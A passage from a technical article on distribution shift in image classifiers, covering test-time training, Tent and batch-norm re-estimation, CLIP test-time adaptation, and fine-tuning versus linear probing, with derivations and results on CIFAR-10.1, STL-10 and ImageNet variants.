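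The standard version is slower than ordinary prediction by a factor of about twice the number of copies times the number of steps. With 32 copies and ten steps, it would take about 640 times as long.

### When a step on one loss lowers the other

Nothing guarantees that better rotation predictions lead to better class predictions. Sun and colleagues give a condition under which a single step does help. Write $g_m$ and $g_s$ for the gradients of the two losses at the current weights $\theta$. Suppose that neither gradient is longer than $G$, and that $g_m$ changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the weights move. Then

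$$\ell_m(\theta-\eta g_s)\ \le\ \ell_m(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g_m,g_s\rangle+\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\|g_s\|^2$$

The inner product $\langle g_m,g_s\rangle$ is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction. The last term accounts for overshooting. If the inner product exceeds some $\epsilon>0$ and the step size is $\eta=\epsilon/(\beta G^2)$, the middle term lowers the bound by more than $\epsilon^2/(\beta G^2)$ and the last term raises it by at most $\epsilon^2/(2\beta G^2)$. The classification loss therefore falls by more than $\epsilon^2/(2\beta G^2)$. The published theorem also assumes a convex loss, which a deep network doesn't have, but this argument doesn't use convexity.

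Nobody can check the condition on an unlabeled test image, because $g_m$ depends on the label. Sun and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 labels to measure the inner product on 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Its correlation with the improvement in error was 0.93 for standard test-time training and 0.89 for the online version.

Their results on video frames show how test-time training can fail to help. They shrank frames from seven classes to CIFAR-10 size and tested the CIFAR-10 network on them. Compared with joint training alone, standard test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left airplanes at 70.2%. Many of the airplane frames had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation regardless of what the airplane looks like. An airplane in an empty sky may also have no obvious right way up.

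### The result on CIFAR-10.1

Sun and colleagues compared an ordinary 26-layer ResNet with a jointly trained one that stays fixed at test time, and with both versions of test-time training:

| Method | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-10.1 | Error on CIFAR-10-C (highest severity, mean of 15 corruptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.9% | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Joint training, fixed at test time | 8.1% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
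| Test-time training, standard | 7.9% | 15.9% | 31.0% |
| Test-time training, online | 8.2% | no result | 20.4% |

The online version makes over a third fewer errors than joint training on corrupted images. It also beats Sun's earlier domain-adaptation method on 13 of the 15 corruptions, although that method trains on the whole unlabelled test set in advance. Sun and colleagues suggest that the online network does better because it can forget the source distribution, while domain adaptation aims for features that suit both the source and test distributions.

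On CIFAR-10.1, the standard version reduces error by 0.8 points compared with joint training, a net gain of 16 pictures out of 2,000. The 95% interval for one network at this accuracy is about ±1.6 points, but, as in the comparison with and without Cutout, whether the gain exceeds chance depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. It does at the usual 95% level only if no more than about 66 changed, for example 41 corrections and 25 new mistakes. Ten small gradient steps may well change so few, but the number can't be determined from the two published error rates.

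Some of the gain may also be ordinary improvement. Test-time training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.2 points, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10.1 under the linear trend. The remaining half a point, or ten pictures, may be effective robustness.

Sun and colleagues say their method is the first to improve an existing model on CIFAR-10.1, and they call the gain small relative to the drop. It is also small compared with the gain from using a better network. Test-time training brings this ResNet to 84.1%, which is slightly below the ordinary ResNet-110 that Recht and colleagues tested and more than 11 points below their best network, neither of which updates its weights at test time. A stronger network is therefore a better starting point for higher accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and one could then try adding test-time training to it.

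### Adapting an ordinary network

Test-time training needs the rotation branch from the start, so it is no use for a network that somebody else has already trained in the usual way. Two simpler methods work on such networks, provided that they contain batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel (one of the feature maps that a layer computes) as follows:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

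Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and training sets the scale $\gamma$ and offset $b$. At test time a network normally uses the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stored during training. The first method instead computes new ones from each batch of test images, without using a loss or gradient.

The second is *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020). It also re-estimates the statistics, then adjusts $\gamma$ and $b$ by gradient descent to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions on the batch. VADA combined this entropy loss with others, but Tent uses it alone, without source images, and changes less than 1% of the network's weights. To save time, it normally predicts on each batch before updating, so each batch benefits from the updates made on earlier ones.

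On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, an unadapted ResNet-26 had an error rate of 40.8%. Re-estimating each channel's batch-normalization mean and variance on the test data reduced this to 17.3%, and Tent reduced it to 14.3%. Test-time training, which learns from predicting image rotations, had an error rate of 17.5%, so it did about as well as re-estimating the statistics.

Part of that improvement comes from correcting a weakness of batch normalisation. Sun and colleagues mostly used group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately. Before any adaptation, their ordinary ResNet-26 averaged 34.6% error on the severe corruptions with group normalisation and 46.5% with batch normalisation.

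### Why a reproduction leaves little to correct

Suppose a corruption changes every value $z$ in a channel to $cz+d$, with $c>0$, as a loss of contrast and a rise in brightness might do. The new mean is $c\mu+d$ and the new standard deviation is $c\sigma$, so re-estimation gives

$$\frac{(cz+d)-(c\mu+d)}{c\sigma}=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The corruption cancels completely in this case. Real corruptions are more complicated, but noise, blur and fog all change the statistics of the early layers, and re-estimating those statistics undoes part of the change.

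CIFAR-10.1 has ordinary photographs from the same source as CIFAR-10, so its channel statistics should already be close to the stored ones. Re-estimation then replaces averages over 50,000 training images with noisier averages over a small batch. *TTTFlow* (2022), which proposes another form of test-time training, compared the features of the two test sets and found them very similar. It suggests that the shift is more in the content of the pictures, which early-layer statistics may not capture. If CIFAR-10.1 simply has more hard pictures, as in Recht and colleagues' model, rescaling channels will not make those pictures easier to recognise.

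Wang and colleagues report that Tent does not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2, though they give no figures. The small size of CIFAR-10.1 also limits any online method. Its 2,000 images make only about 16 batches of 128, whereas Sun and colleagues found that online accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images was still rising after 50,000.

The makers of CIFAR-10.1 tried to minimise its distribution shift from CIFAR-10, but some papers describe it misleadingly. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) says the images were selected to be more challenging, and *TTTFlow* says the aim was to maximise the shift. *AR-TTA* (2023) correctly treats the shift as very slight and uses the set to test adaptation under those conditions.

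### Evidence from natural shifts

*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) pointed out that researchers had tested most batch and online methods only on corruptions. Many still test only on corruptions; for example, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares re-estimation, Tent and a later variant on CIFAR-10-C. Exceptions now include *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (2026), which uses shifts between datasets of facial expressions.

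*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for reproductions, running more than 20 methods on CLIP and ImageNet in one code base. Averaged over four natural shifts (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, renditions and sketches), unadapted CLIP scores 57.2%, Tent 57.6% and DeYO, a more selective method that also adjusts normalisation layers, 57.9%. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, they score 25.5%, 26.9% and 35.0%. Adjusting normalisation layers thus raises the score by up to 9.5 points on corruptions but by less than one point on natural shifts.

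Other methods do better on natural shifts. TPT adds adjustable vectors to the text that describes each class. It makes many altered views of one test image, keeps those with confident predictions and adjusts the vectors to minimise the entropy of the average prediction. TPS adjusts the stored representation of each class instead. OnZeta changes no weights and keeps a running estimate of how common each class is.

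| Method | ImageNet | Gain | ImageNetV2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 66.7% | | 60.9% | |
| BATCLIP (normalisation layers) | 66.9% | 0.2 | 60.9% | 0.1 |
| TPT | 68.9% | 2.1 | 63.1% | 2.2 |
| TPS | 70.3% | 3.6 | 64.0% | 3.2 |
| OnZeta | 71.1% | 4.4 | 63.3% | 2.5 |

The methods in the table make CLIP a better ImageNet classifier without closing the gap between the original test set and ImageNetV2. Gains of two or three points on ImageNetV2 look much better than Tent's result there, but every method in the table gains about as much or more on the original set. The pattern is different on ImageNet-A, where TPS gains 10.6 points.

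TPT's gain may not require changing the model. ZERO takes a vote among the model's confident predictions on the different views, without a gradient step, and scores 63.3% on ImageNetV2, slightly above TPT. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of such methods comes from using extra views and choosing the reliable ones.

### Confident mistakes

Entropy minimisation trusts the model's own predictions. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the first, $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its score and $H$ the entropy. Then

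$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

so lowering the entropy pushes $z$ further from zero, on whichever side it already is. A prediction of 60% becomes more confident whether it is right or wrong. In the terms of Sun and colleagues' condition, the entropy gradient for a single image agrees with the classification gradient exactly when the prediction is already correct. An image can't correct its own mistake this way. It can only benefit from changes that other, correctly classified images make to the shared weights.

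Tent should therefore work when most of the network's initial predictions are correct, but it may increase the error otherwise. When Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network from handwritten digits to house numbers, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Errors can also build up over a stream of images. TPT normally resets the model after every image. When Huang and colleagues removed the resets, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%. Online training on rotations doesn't carry this risk, because the rotation labels are always correct. Sun and colleagues' network lost only 0.1 points of accuracy after training this way on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet images.

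*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes two later methods that try to learn only from trustworthy predictions. EATA updates the model only on images whose predictions have entropy below a threshold. SAR looks for weights around which the entropy stays low, much as sharpness-aware minimisation does with the training loss.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) gives an indication of how trustworthy confident predictions on CIFAR-10.1 are. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. It scores every label and includes those that pass a threshold fitted on labelled calibration images. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta examine what happens when the calibration images have no labels and the classifier's own predictions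 are used instead. With a target rate of 80%, this amounts to keeping the prediction for roughly the most confident 80% of images and returning an empty set for the rest.

If those predictions were all correct, the sets would contain the right label about 80% of the time. Averaged over ten classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the actual rate was 62.5% on CIFAR-10.1 and 60.5% on CIFAR-10.2. About 22% of the accepted labels were therefore wrong on CIFAR-10.1, and about 25% on CIFAR-10.2. Fitting the threshold on labelled CIFAR-10 images alone came closer to the 80% target (66.2% and 63.9%).

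These were small convolutional classifiers, and stronger ones would do better. With true labels for calibration, the classifiers needed an average of 1.35 labels per image to reach 80% on CIFAR-10.1, which implies that their single best guess was right less than 80% of the time. A Wide ResNet with 89.7% accuracy is wrong on only 10.3% of images, so at most 13% of the most confident four fifths of its predictions can be wrong. Siahkali and colleagues also propose a remedy that replaces the least certain predictions with random labels during calibration. It raised the rate on CIFAR-10.1 to 91.8% but required 2.3 labels per image.

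### Small batches and unbalanced classes

Re-estimated statistics are noisier when the batch is small. If a channel's average varies between images with a standard deviation of $s$, its mean over a batch of $n$ images has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, which is $0.09s$ for 128 images and $0.5s$ for four. Sun and colleagues, whose batches contain copies of a single image, therefore chose group normalisation. They found that their online version did not work at all with batch normalisation. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) tries to adapt from single images using the classifier's geometry.

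A large batch can still give misleading statistics if its classes are unbalanced. Suppose a channel averages 1 on ships and 0 on everything else. In a batch with equal numbers of all ten classes, its mean is 0.1, so ships average 0.9 after the mean is subtracted. In a batch of only ships, the mean is 1, and subtracting it removes the evidence that the images show ships. Entropy minimisation can then reinforce the resulting mistakes.

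The standard tests avoid this problem because they shuffle the images and most of the test sets have balanced classes. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) calls such conditions "mild" and contrasts them with "wild" ones, in which the mix of classes changes over time, images arrive one by one, or several kinds of shift occur together. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tests on versions of CIFAR-10.1 in which some classes are much rarer than others.

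An uneven mix of classes can even help a method designed to account for it. Huang and colleagues tested CLIP on streams in which images of the same class tended to arrive together. Most adaptation methods stayed about as accurate as unadapted CLIP and did worse as this bunching increased. MOON, which classifies each batch jointly and accounts for the mix of classes, did better as the bunching increased and reached 71.0% accuracy when the classes arrived one after another.

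## Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining on images from outside CIFAR-10 changes the network that CIFAR-10 training starts from, unlike test-time training, which adjusts an already trained network. After pretraining, engineers fine-tune the network on labelled CIFAR-10 images.

The method used to adapt a pretrained network can matter a lot on STL-10. In one study, two ways of adapting the same network gave nearly equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 82.4% and 90.7% on STL-10. On CIFAR-10.1, the study's methods differed only about as much as their CIFAR-10 accuracy would predict. The network had learned its features from ImageNet, which is also the source of STL-10's labelled images, so those images were much like the ones it had already seen.

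### Three ways to adapt a network

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) divides a pretrained network into a feature extractor and a head, the last layer, which turns features into class scores. Linear probing trains a new head and leaves the feature extractor frozen. Fine-tuning starts from a random head and updates all the weights. LP-FT does linear probing first, then fine-tunes all the weights, starting from the probed head. Engineers had sometimes used this sequence before, but not to improve out-of-distribution accuracy.

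For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Kumar and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v2 on ImageNet-1k, the part of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and over a million pictures. MoCo-v2 trains the network, without labels, to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned the network for 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, trying six learning rates and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images. They used STL-10 and CIFAR-10.1 only for the final scoring. Each figure below is an average over three runs. The last column applies the typical probit loss of 0.45 to each CIFAR-10 accuracy, as for the source-only methods.

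| Method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Expected on CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.3% | 82.4% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| Linear probing | 91.8% | 85.1% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| LP-FT | 97.5% | 90.7% | 93.5% | 93.4% |

Linear probing is 2.7 points more accurate than fine-tuning on STL-10, but 5.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 9.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10.1. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) is the most accurate on all three test sets.

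Kumar and colleagues ran the same comparison on ten shifts in all. On average, linear probing scored 66.2% on the shifted images, fine-tuning 59.3% and LP-FT 68.9%. Linear probing beat fine-tuning on every shift except CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which are both reproductions of the dataset used for training.

The average lead of 6.9 points comes mostly from three shifts where linear probing led by 18 to 24 points: DomainNet (from sketches to photographs, paintings and clip art), ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The pretrained network in all three was a version of CLIP. On the other seven shifts, linear probing led by about 1.2 points on average.

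### Feature distortion

The proposed explanation for fine-tuning's losses starts from a network with no curved functions in it:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

The matrix $B$ turns an input of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, and the head $v$ weights the features to give a single number. Suppose that the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds their correct outputs. The training loss is $\|XB^\top v - Y\|^2$, and its gradient with respect to the feature extractor is

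$$\nabla_B = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

Let $u$ be a direction orthogonal to every training input. Then $Xu = 0$, so $\nabla_B u = 0$, and training never changes $Bu$, the features that $u$ produces. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features along directions present in the training data but not along directions orthogonal to it. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. For images, an orthogonal direction might be a fine texture that CIFAR-10's small images lack.

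Distortion does no harm on new images from the source, because the head has adjusted to their changed features. But inputs that point in directions other than those of the source images keep their original features, and training has not fitted the head to these.

### An example with two weights

The effect is easy to compute with two inputs and one feature. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, so the true weights are $(1, 1)$. Pretraining has found the feature $B = (0.707, 0.707)$, which points in the same direction as the true weights. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with correct output 1, and the head $v$ starts at zero.

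Linear probing changes only $v$. This requires $0.707\,v = 1$, so $v = 1.414$, and the network's overall weights are $1.414 \times (0.707, 0.707) = (1, 1)$. This network is correct on every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

Fine-tuning changes $v$ and the first feature weight $b_1$ together. The second feature weight $b_2$ stays at 0.707, because the training input has a zero in that place. With tiny steps, known as gradient flow, the two weights change at the rates

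$$\dot v = -2(vb_1 - 1)\,b_1, \qquad \dot b_1 = -2(vb_1-1)\,v$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ gives the same right-hand side, so $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow at the same rate and their difference never changes. Since $b_2$ is fixed, the squared head minus the squared length of the whole feature is constant too. At the start, $v^2 - b_1^2 = 0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. Training ends when $vb_1 = 1$. Writing $q$ for the final $b_1^2$ gives

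$$q\,(q - 0.5) = 1, \qquad q = \frac{0.5+\sqrt{4.25}}{2} \approx 1.281$$

| Method | Head | Feature | Overall weights | Output for (0, 1), which should be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0 | (0.707, 0.707) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Linear probing | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.884 | (1.132, 0.707) | (1, 0.625) | 0.625 |
| LP-FT | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | (1, 1) | 1 |

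Fine-tuning fits the training input partly by raising the head $v$ and partly by stretching the feature along the first direction. The head therefore stops at 0.884, which is too small for the second direction. Stopping early doesn't help, because the second weight is always $0.707v$ and $v$ only rises during training, so that weight is even further from 1 at any earlier time.

LP-FT begins its second stage at the linear-probing solution. The training error there is already zero, so the gradient is zero and nothing moves.

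The result depends on the pretrained feature. If pretraining had found $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, linear probing would give the weights $(1, 1.33)$ and fine-tuning would give $(1, 0.73)$, so fine-tuning would have the smaller error on the second input, 0.27 against 0.33. Fine-tuning still makes the second weight too small relative to the feature, but this feature gives the second input too much weight, so the two errors partly cancel. With $(0.8, 0.6)$, the feature gives the second input too little weight and the errors add up. Linear probing then gives 0.75 for the second weight and fine-tuning only 0.51.

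### What the theorem assumes

The general theorem covers inputs with many dimensions and puts a floor under the error of fine-tuning. Let $S$ be the span of the training inputs, which means every direction that one can build by adding and scaling them. Then at every moment of fine-tuning,

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

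Here $L_{\text{ood}}$ is the average squared error on the shifted inputs and $w_\star$ is the list of true overall weights. The other symbols carry the assumptions:

- $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones. The floor is useful only when $\epsilon$ is small, so the features must be good. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this can happen when pretraining has covered unlabelled or weakly labelled inputs of both the source and the shifted kind.
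- $\Sigma$ describes how the shifted inputs vary, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is their variation in the direction where they vary least. It must be above zero, so shifted inputs must vary in directions outside the training span as well.
- $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the pretrained features respond to directions outside the training span.
- $\varphi$ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal head $v_\star$, with $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$.

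In the two-weight example, $c = 0.707$, $k = 1$, $\varphi = 2$, $\|w_\star\| = 1.414$ and $\epsilon = 0$. If the shifted inputs vary equally in both directions, the floor is about 0.24, and the actual root-mean-square error of the fine-tuned network is 0.375. (The theorem formally requires at least three input dimensions here, but adding an irrelevant third input changes neither number.)

The proof generalises the conserved quantity in the example. Features never change outside the span of the training inputs, so the head must come close to the ideal one to be right there. If the head starts far from the ideal, it must move a long way to reach it, which also changes the features of the training inputs and makes them wrong. Some inputs therefore get large errors whether or not the head comes close to the ideal.

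As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible relative to fine-tuning's. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has the lower ID error because it can correct them, and no head can fit the training data without that correction.

The theory for LP-FT is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues prove that LP-FT has zero OOD error if the pretrained features are perfect, but so does linear probing alone. They could not find an upper limit on LP-FT's error with imperfect features. The theory explains why LP-FT should do less damage than fine-tuning, but not why it beats linear probing on STL-10 by 5.6 points.

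### Evidence from real networks

Kumar and colleagues measured how far the ResNet-50's features moved during adaptation. On CIFAR-10 images, the average distance was 0.0223 for fine-tuning and 0.0007 for LP-FT, about thirty times less. This is consistent with the idea that the features change less when fine-tuning starts from a good head.

The evidence that fine-tuning distorts features is weaker. In the linear theory, fine-tuning doesn't change features outside the training span. On Living-17, a task with 17 groups of animals in which the test images show different species or breeds from the training images, fine-tuning moved features by 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The difference has the predicted sign, as it did in nine of ten comparisons across datasets and methods, but the OOD features still moved 89% as far as the ID ones. Real OOD images no doubt share many directions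 with the training images, so these similar changes don't refute the theory.

Fine-tuning might also do badly on STL-10 because it runs for too long or at too high a learning rate. When the learning rate and stopping point were chosen by accuracy on the shifted test images, fine-tuning reached 86.0% on STL-10 and linear probing 86.5%, so most of the original gap disappeared. On satellite photographs from new continents, fine-tuning overtook linear probing, 40.2% to 37.1%. Linear probing still had the higher average over all ten shifts, 67.1% to 61.3%, but the claim that fine-tuning does not catch up at any point in training is too strong for real networks.

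Even with settings chosen using STL-10's labels, fine-tuning scores 4.7 points lower on STL-10 than LP-FT did without them. When both methods had reached 97.2% on CIFAR-10, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL-10 and fine-tuning scored 81.8%. Because their ID accuracy was equal, the 8.4-point gap is a difference in effective robustness.

Other ways of protecting the pretrained features also help. On Living-17, fine-tuning scored 77.7% on the shifted images. Using a learning rate ten times higher for the head raised this to 80.4%, and penalizing changes to the feature extractor's pretrained weights raised it to 80.0%. LP-FT reached 82.6%.

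Feature quality matters, as the theory predicts. Fine-tuning beat linear probing on Living-17 for both in-distribution images (96% to 92%) and out-of-distribution images (71% to 66%) when the pretrained network was MoCo-v1, an older model whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse.

### Is STL-10 out of distribution here?

STL-10 is out of distribution relative to the labelled CIFAR-10 images, but much less so relative to the ImageNet images used to pretrain the feature extractor. Some STL-10 images may also be in that pretraining set.

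With a probe on frozen features, accuracy fell by 9.1 points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of the training set, but by only 6.7 points to STL-10, a different collection. This suggests that STL-10 was the more familiar test set. The two drops aren't strictly comparable, since STL-10 has only nine of CIFAR-10's classes and its pictures may be easier. After fine-tuning, the order was reversed, and accuracy fell by 5.0 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 14.9 on STL-10.

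This may explain why linear probing is more accurate than fine-tuning on STL-10 but less accurate on CIFAR-10.1. Frozen features suit ImageNet-like pictures, so a head trained on CIFAR-10 carries over well to STL-10. They suit CIFAR-10's small pictures less well, and fine-tuning corrects that. CIFAR-10.1 has the same kind of small pictures from the same source, so it gets nearly all the benefit of the correction. Fine-tuning also distorts the features, but this can do little damage on CIFAR-10.1 because its pictures vary in few directions that are new relative to CIFAR-10. LP-FT makes much of the correction while changing the features very little.

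Pretraining on ImageNet is within the rules of the study, because the theory assumes that pretraining covers the shifted images. But it makes LP-FT's 90.7% fairer to compare with domain adaptation results than with those of Cutout or mixup. Sun and colleagues' adapted network reached 82.1% on STL-10, but it was a different network and used a far smaller unlabelled set, so even these two results are only loosely comparable.

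The same overlap affects other shifts in the study. Living-17 and Entity-30, a similar task with 30 broader categories, are built from ImageNet, and the networks for them were pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures. Pretraining therefore included the species that are missing from the labelled training data. For satellite photographs, the networks were pretrained on unlabelled photographs from the same dataset.

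A second set of Living-17 results helps to separate the effect of this overlap from that of the adaptation method. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with two CLIP networks:

| Pretrained network | Linear probing: ID, OOD | Fine-tuning: ID, OOD | LP-FT: ID, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 96.5%, 82.2% | 97.1%, 77.7% | 97.8%, 82.6% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 (web) | 94.7%, 78.6% | 94.7%, 67.3% | 95.6%, 77.0% |
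| CLIP ViT-B/16 (web) | 97.5%, 87.6% | 97.8%, 81.5% | 98.0%, 86.1% |

On the shifted images, fine-tuning still scores below linear probing, so its disadvantage doesn't depend on pretraining with ImageNet itself. But LP-FT now scores slightly below linear probing too. CLIP's web pictures surely include many animals, and possibly some ImageNet photographs, so this test removes only the most direct overlap. A cleaner test for STL-10 would repeat the comparison with a network pretrained without ImageNet pictures, or at least without near-duplicates of STL-10 images.

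Frozen features can fail badly on images that pretraining did not cover. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained new heads on frozen CLIP and ImageNet networks to classify handwritten digits, then added Gaussian noise to the test images in ten steps. On clean digits, the pretrained networks did as well as networks trained from scratch. At the first step, with a standard deviation of only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the CLIP ResNet-50 and the network trained from scratch widened by more than 40 points.

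On rotated digits, by contrast, the pretrained networks were only slightly worse than the others at small angles and much better at large ones. Li and colleagues suspect that noisy pictures are very rare in the pretraining data and that rotated ones are more common. On noisy and blurred ImageNet photographs of birds, networks pretrained on ImageNet were more robust than CLIP, so training on the same source again appeared to help. Li and colleagues did not compare linear probing with full fine-tuning, so their results suggest limits to the benefit of frozen features but do not show that fine-tuning would have done better.

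### Zero-shot and fine-tuned models

Kumar and colleagues' results on STL-10 seem to conflict with what Miller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.2. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet and found that accuracy rose on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, but the networks stayed on the line fitted to models trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

Zero-shot models, which classify CIFAR-10 images without training on CIFAR-10, did deviate from the line. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes by enlarging the CIFAR-10 images and allowing only predictions that correspond to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For CLIP, they built the classification head from text descriptions of the classes. The ImageNet networks formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets, and the two CLIP models fell between the two lines.

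Zero-shot models train on neither CIFAR-10 nor CIFAR-10.2. If the drop came entirely from fitting the peculiarities of CIFAR-10's training images, these models should score equally on both test sets. They still lose some accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, so its images also seem somewhat harder for current networks, and both causes probably contribute to the drop.

The results are compatible if the benefit of pretraining depends on the shift. On CIFAR-10.1, all three of Kumar and colleagues' methods fall within a point of the accuracy that the linear trend predicts, as do fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-10.2. The large differences in effective robustness appear on STL-10, where ImageNet pretraining supplies relevant information. CIFAR-10 and its reproductions come from the same pool of Tiny Images, and ImageNet seems unlikely to contain information about how they differ.

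Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model allows for this, since pretraining data may contain information about the shift. In their experiments, ImageNet pretraining put networks on a different line for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images. They suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions but help little when every picture is taken from above.

Feature distortion can't be the only reason adapted networks return to the trend line on reproduced test sets. Linear probing leaves the features unchanged, yet the probed network's 82.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is exactly what the trend predicts. Training a head on CIFAR-10 is apparently enough to remove any effective robustness the pretrained features might have offered on CIFAR-10.1.

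### How the advantage disappears

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, followed this process by testing networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data. They adapted AlexNet, VGG and several ResNets, all pretrained on ImageNet, to CIFAR-10 and measured effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1. It rose to a peak, then gradually vanished as training converged. The same kinds of network trained from random weights never had much effective robustness.

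Effective robustness fell after its peak even though accuracy on both test sets kept improving, because the CIFAR-10.1 accuracy predicted by the linear trend rose faster than the network's actual accuracy and caught up with it. Stopping at the peak would therefore give a network with more effective robustness but lower accuracy on both sets, which is rarely desirable.

The peak was higher after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and higher still after pretraining on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million pictures. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images gave a higher peak but lower final accuracy than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then on the smaller ImageNet-1k had a peak about one point lower than a network pretrained only on ImageNet-21k.

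Near the peak, the networks correctly classified some pictures that ordinary models got wrong. Among ImageNet's test pictures, 4.8% were misclassified by every ordinary model in the comparison. A large JFT-pretrained network stopped at its peak classified 237 of these correctly, or about 10%, and zero-shot CLIP classified about 8% correctly. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 and saw no pattern. These results fit Mania and Sra's explanation of the linear trend, which requires that a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. Networks at their peak violate that condition, but the JFT network satisfied it again after further fine-tuning.

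Preventing a network from forgetting its pretraining task is not enough to preserve its effective robustness during fine-tuning. By the time a ResNet-18 reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 69% to 39%. When Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 63%, but the network kept no more effective robustness than it did when fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 alone.

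They also started fine-tuning from the pretrained head, using the ImageNet classes that correspond to CIFAR-10's. As in LP-FT, the head is already sensible when the features begin to change. Starting from this head made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.1 at the end of training. LP-FT also lies on the line there, and both results suggest that a good starting head does little for effective robustness on a reproduction.

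A single JFT-pretrained network fine-tuned on ImageNet lost all its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but kept some under the larger shifts of ImageNet-R and of ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual scenes. Because only the test set changed, this is good support for attributing the difference between the STL-10 and CIFAR-10.2 results to the kind of shift.

### Averaging the weights

Fine-tuning CLIP usually raises accuracy on the new task and can lower it on shifted images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, propose to keep both models and average their weights. With $\theta_0$ for the zero-shot model's weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned model's, their method, WiSE-FT, uses

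$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

"Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models" recommends $\alpha = 0.5$, an equal average of the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, when nothing is known about the target distribution. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either of the two original models.

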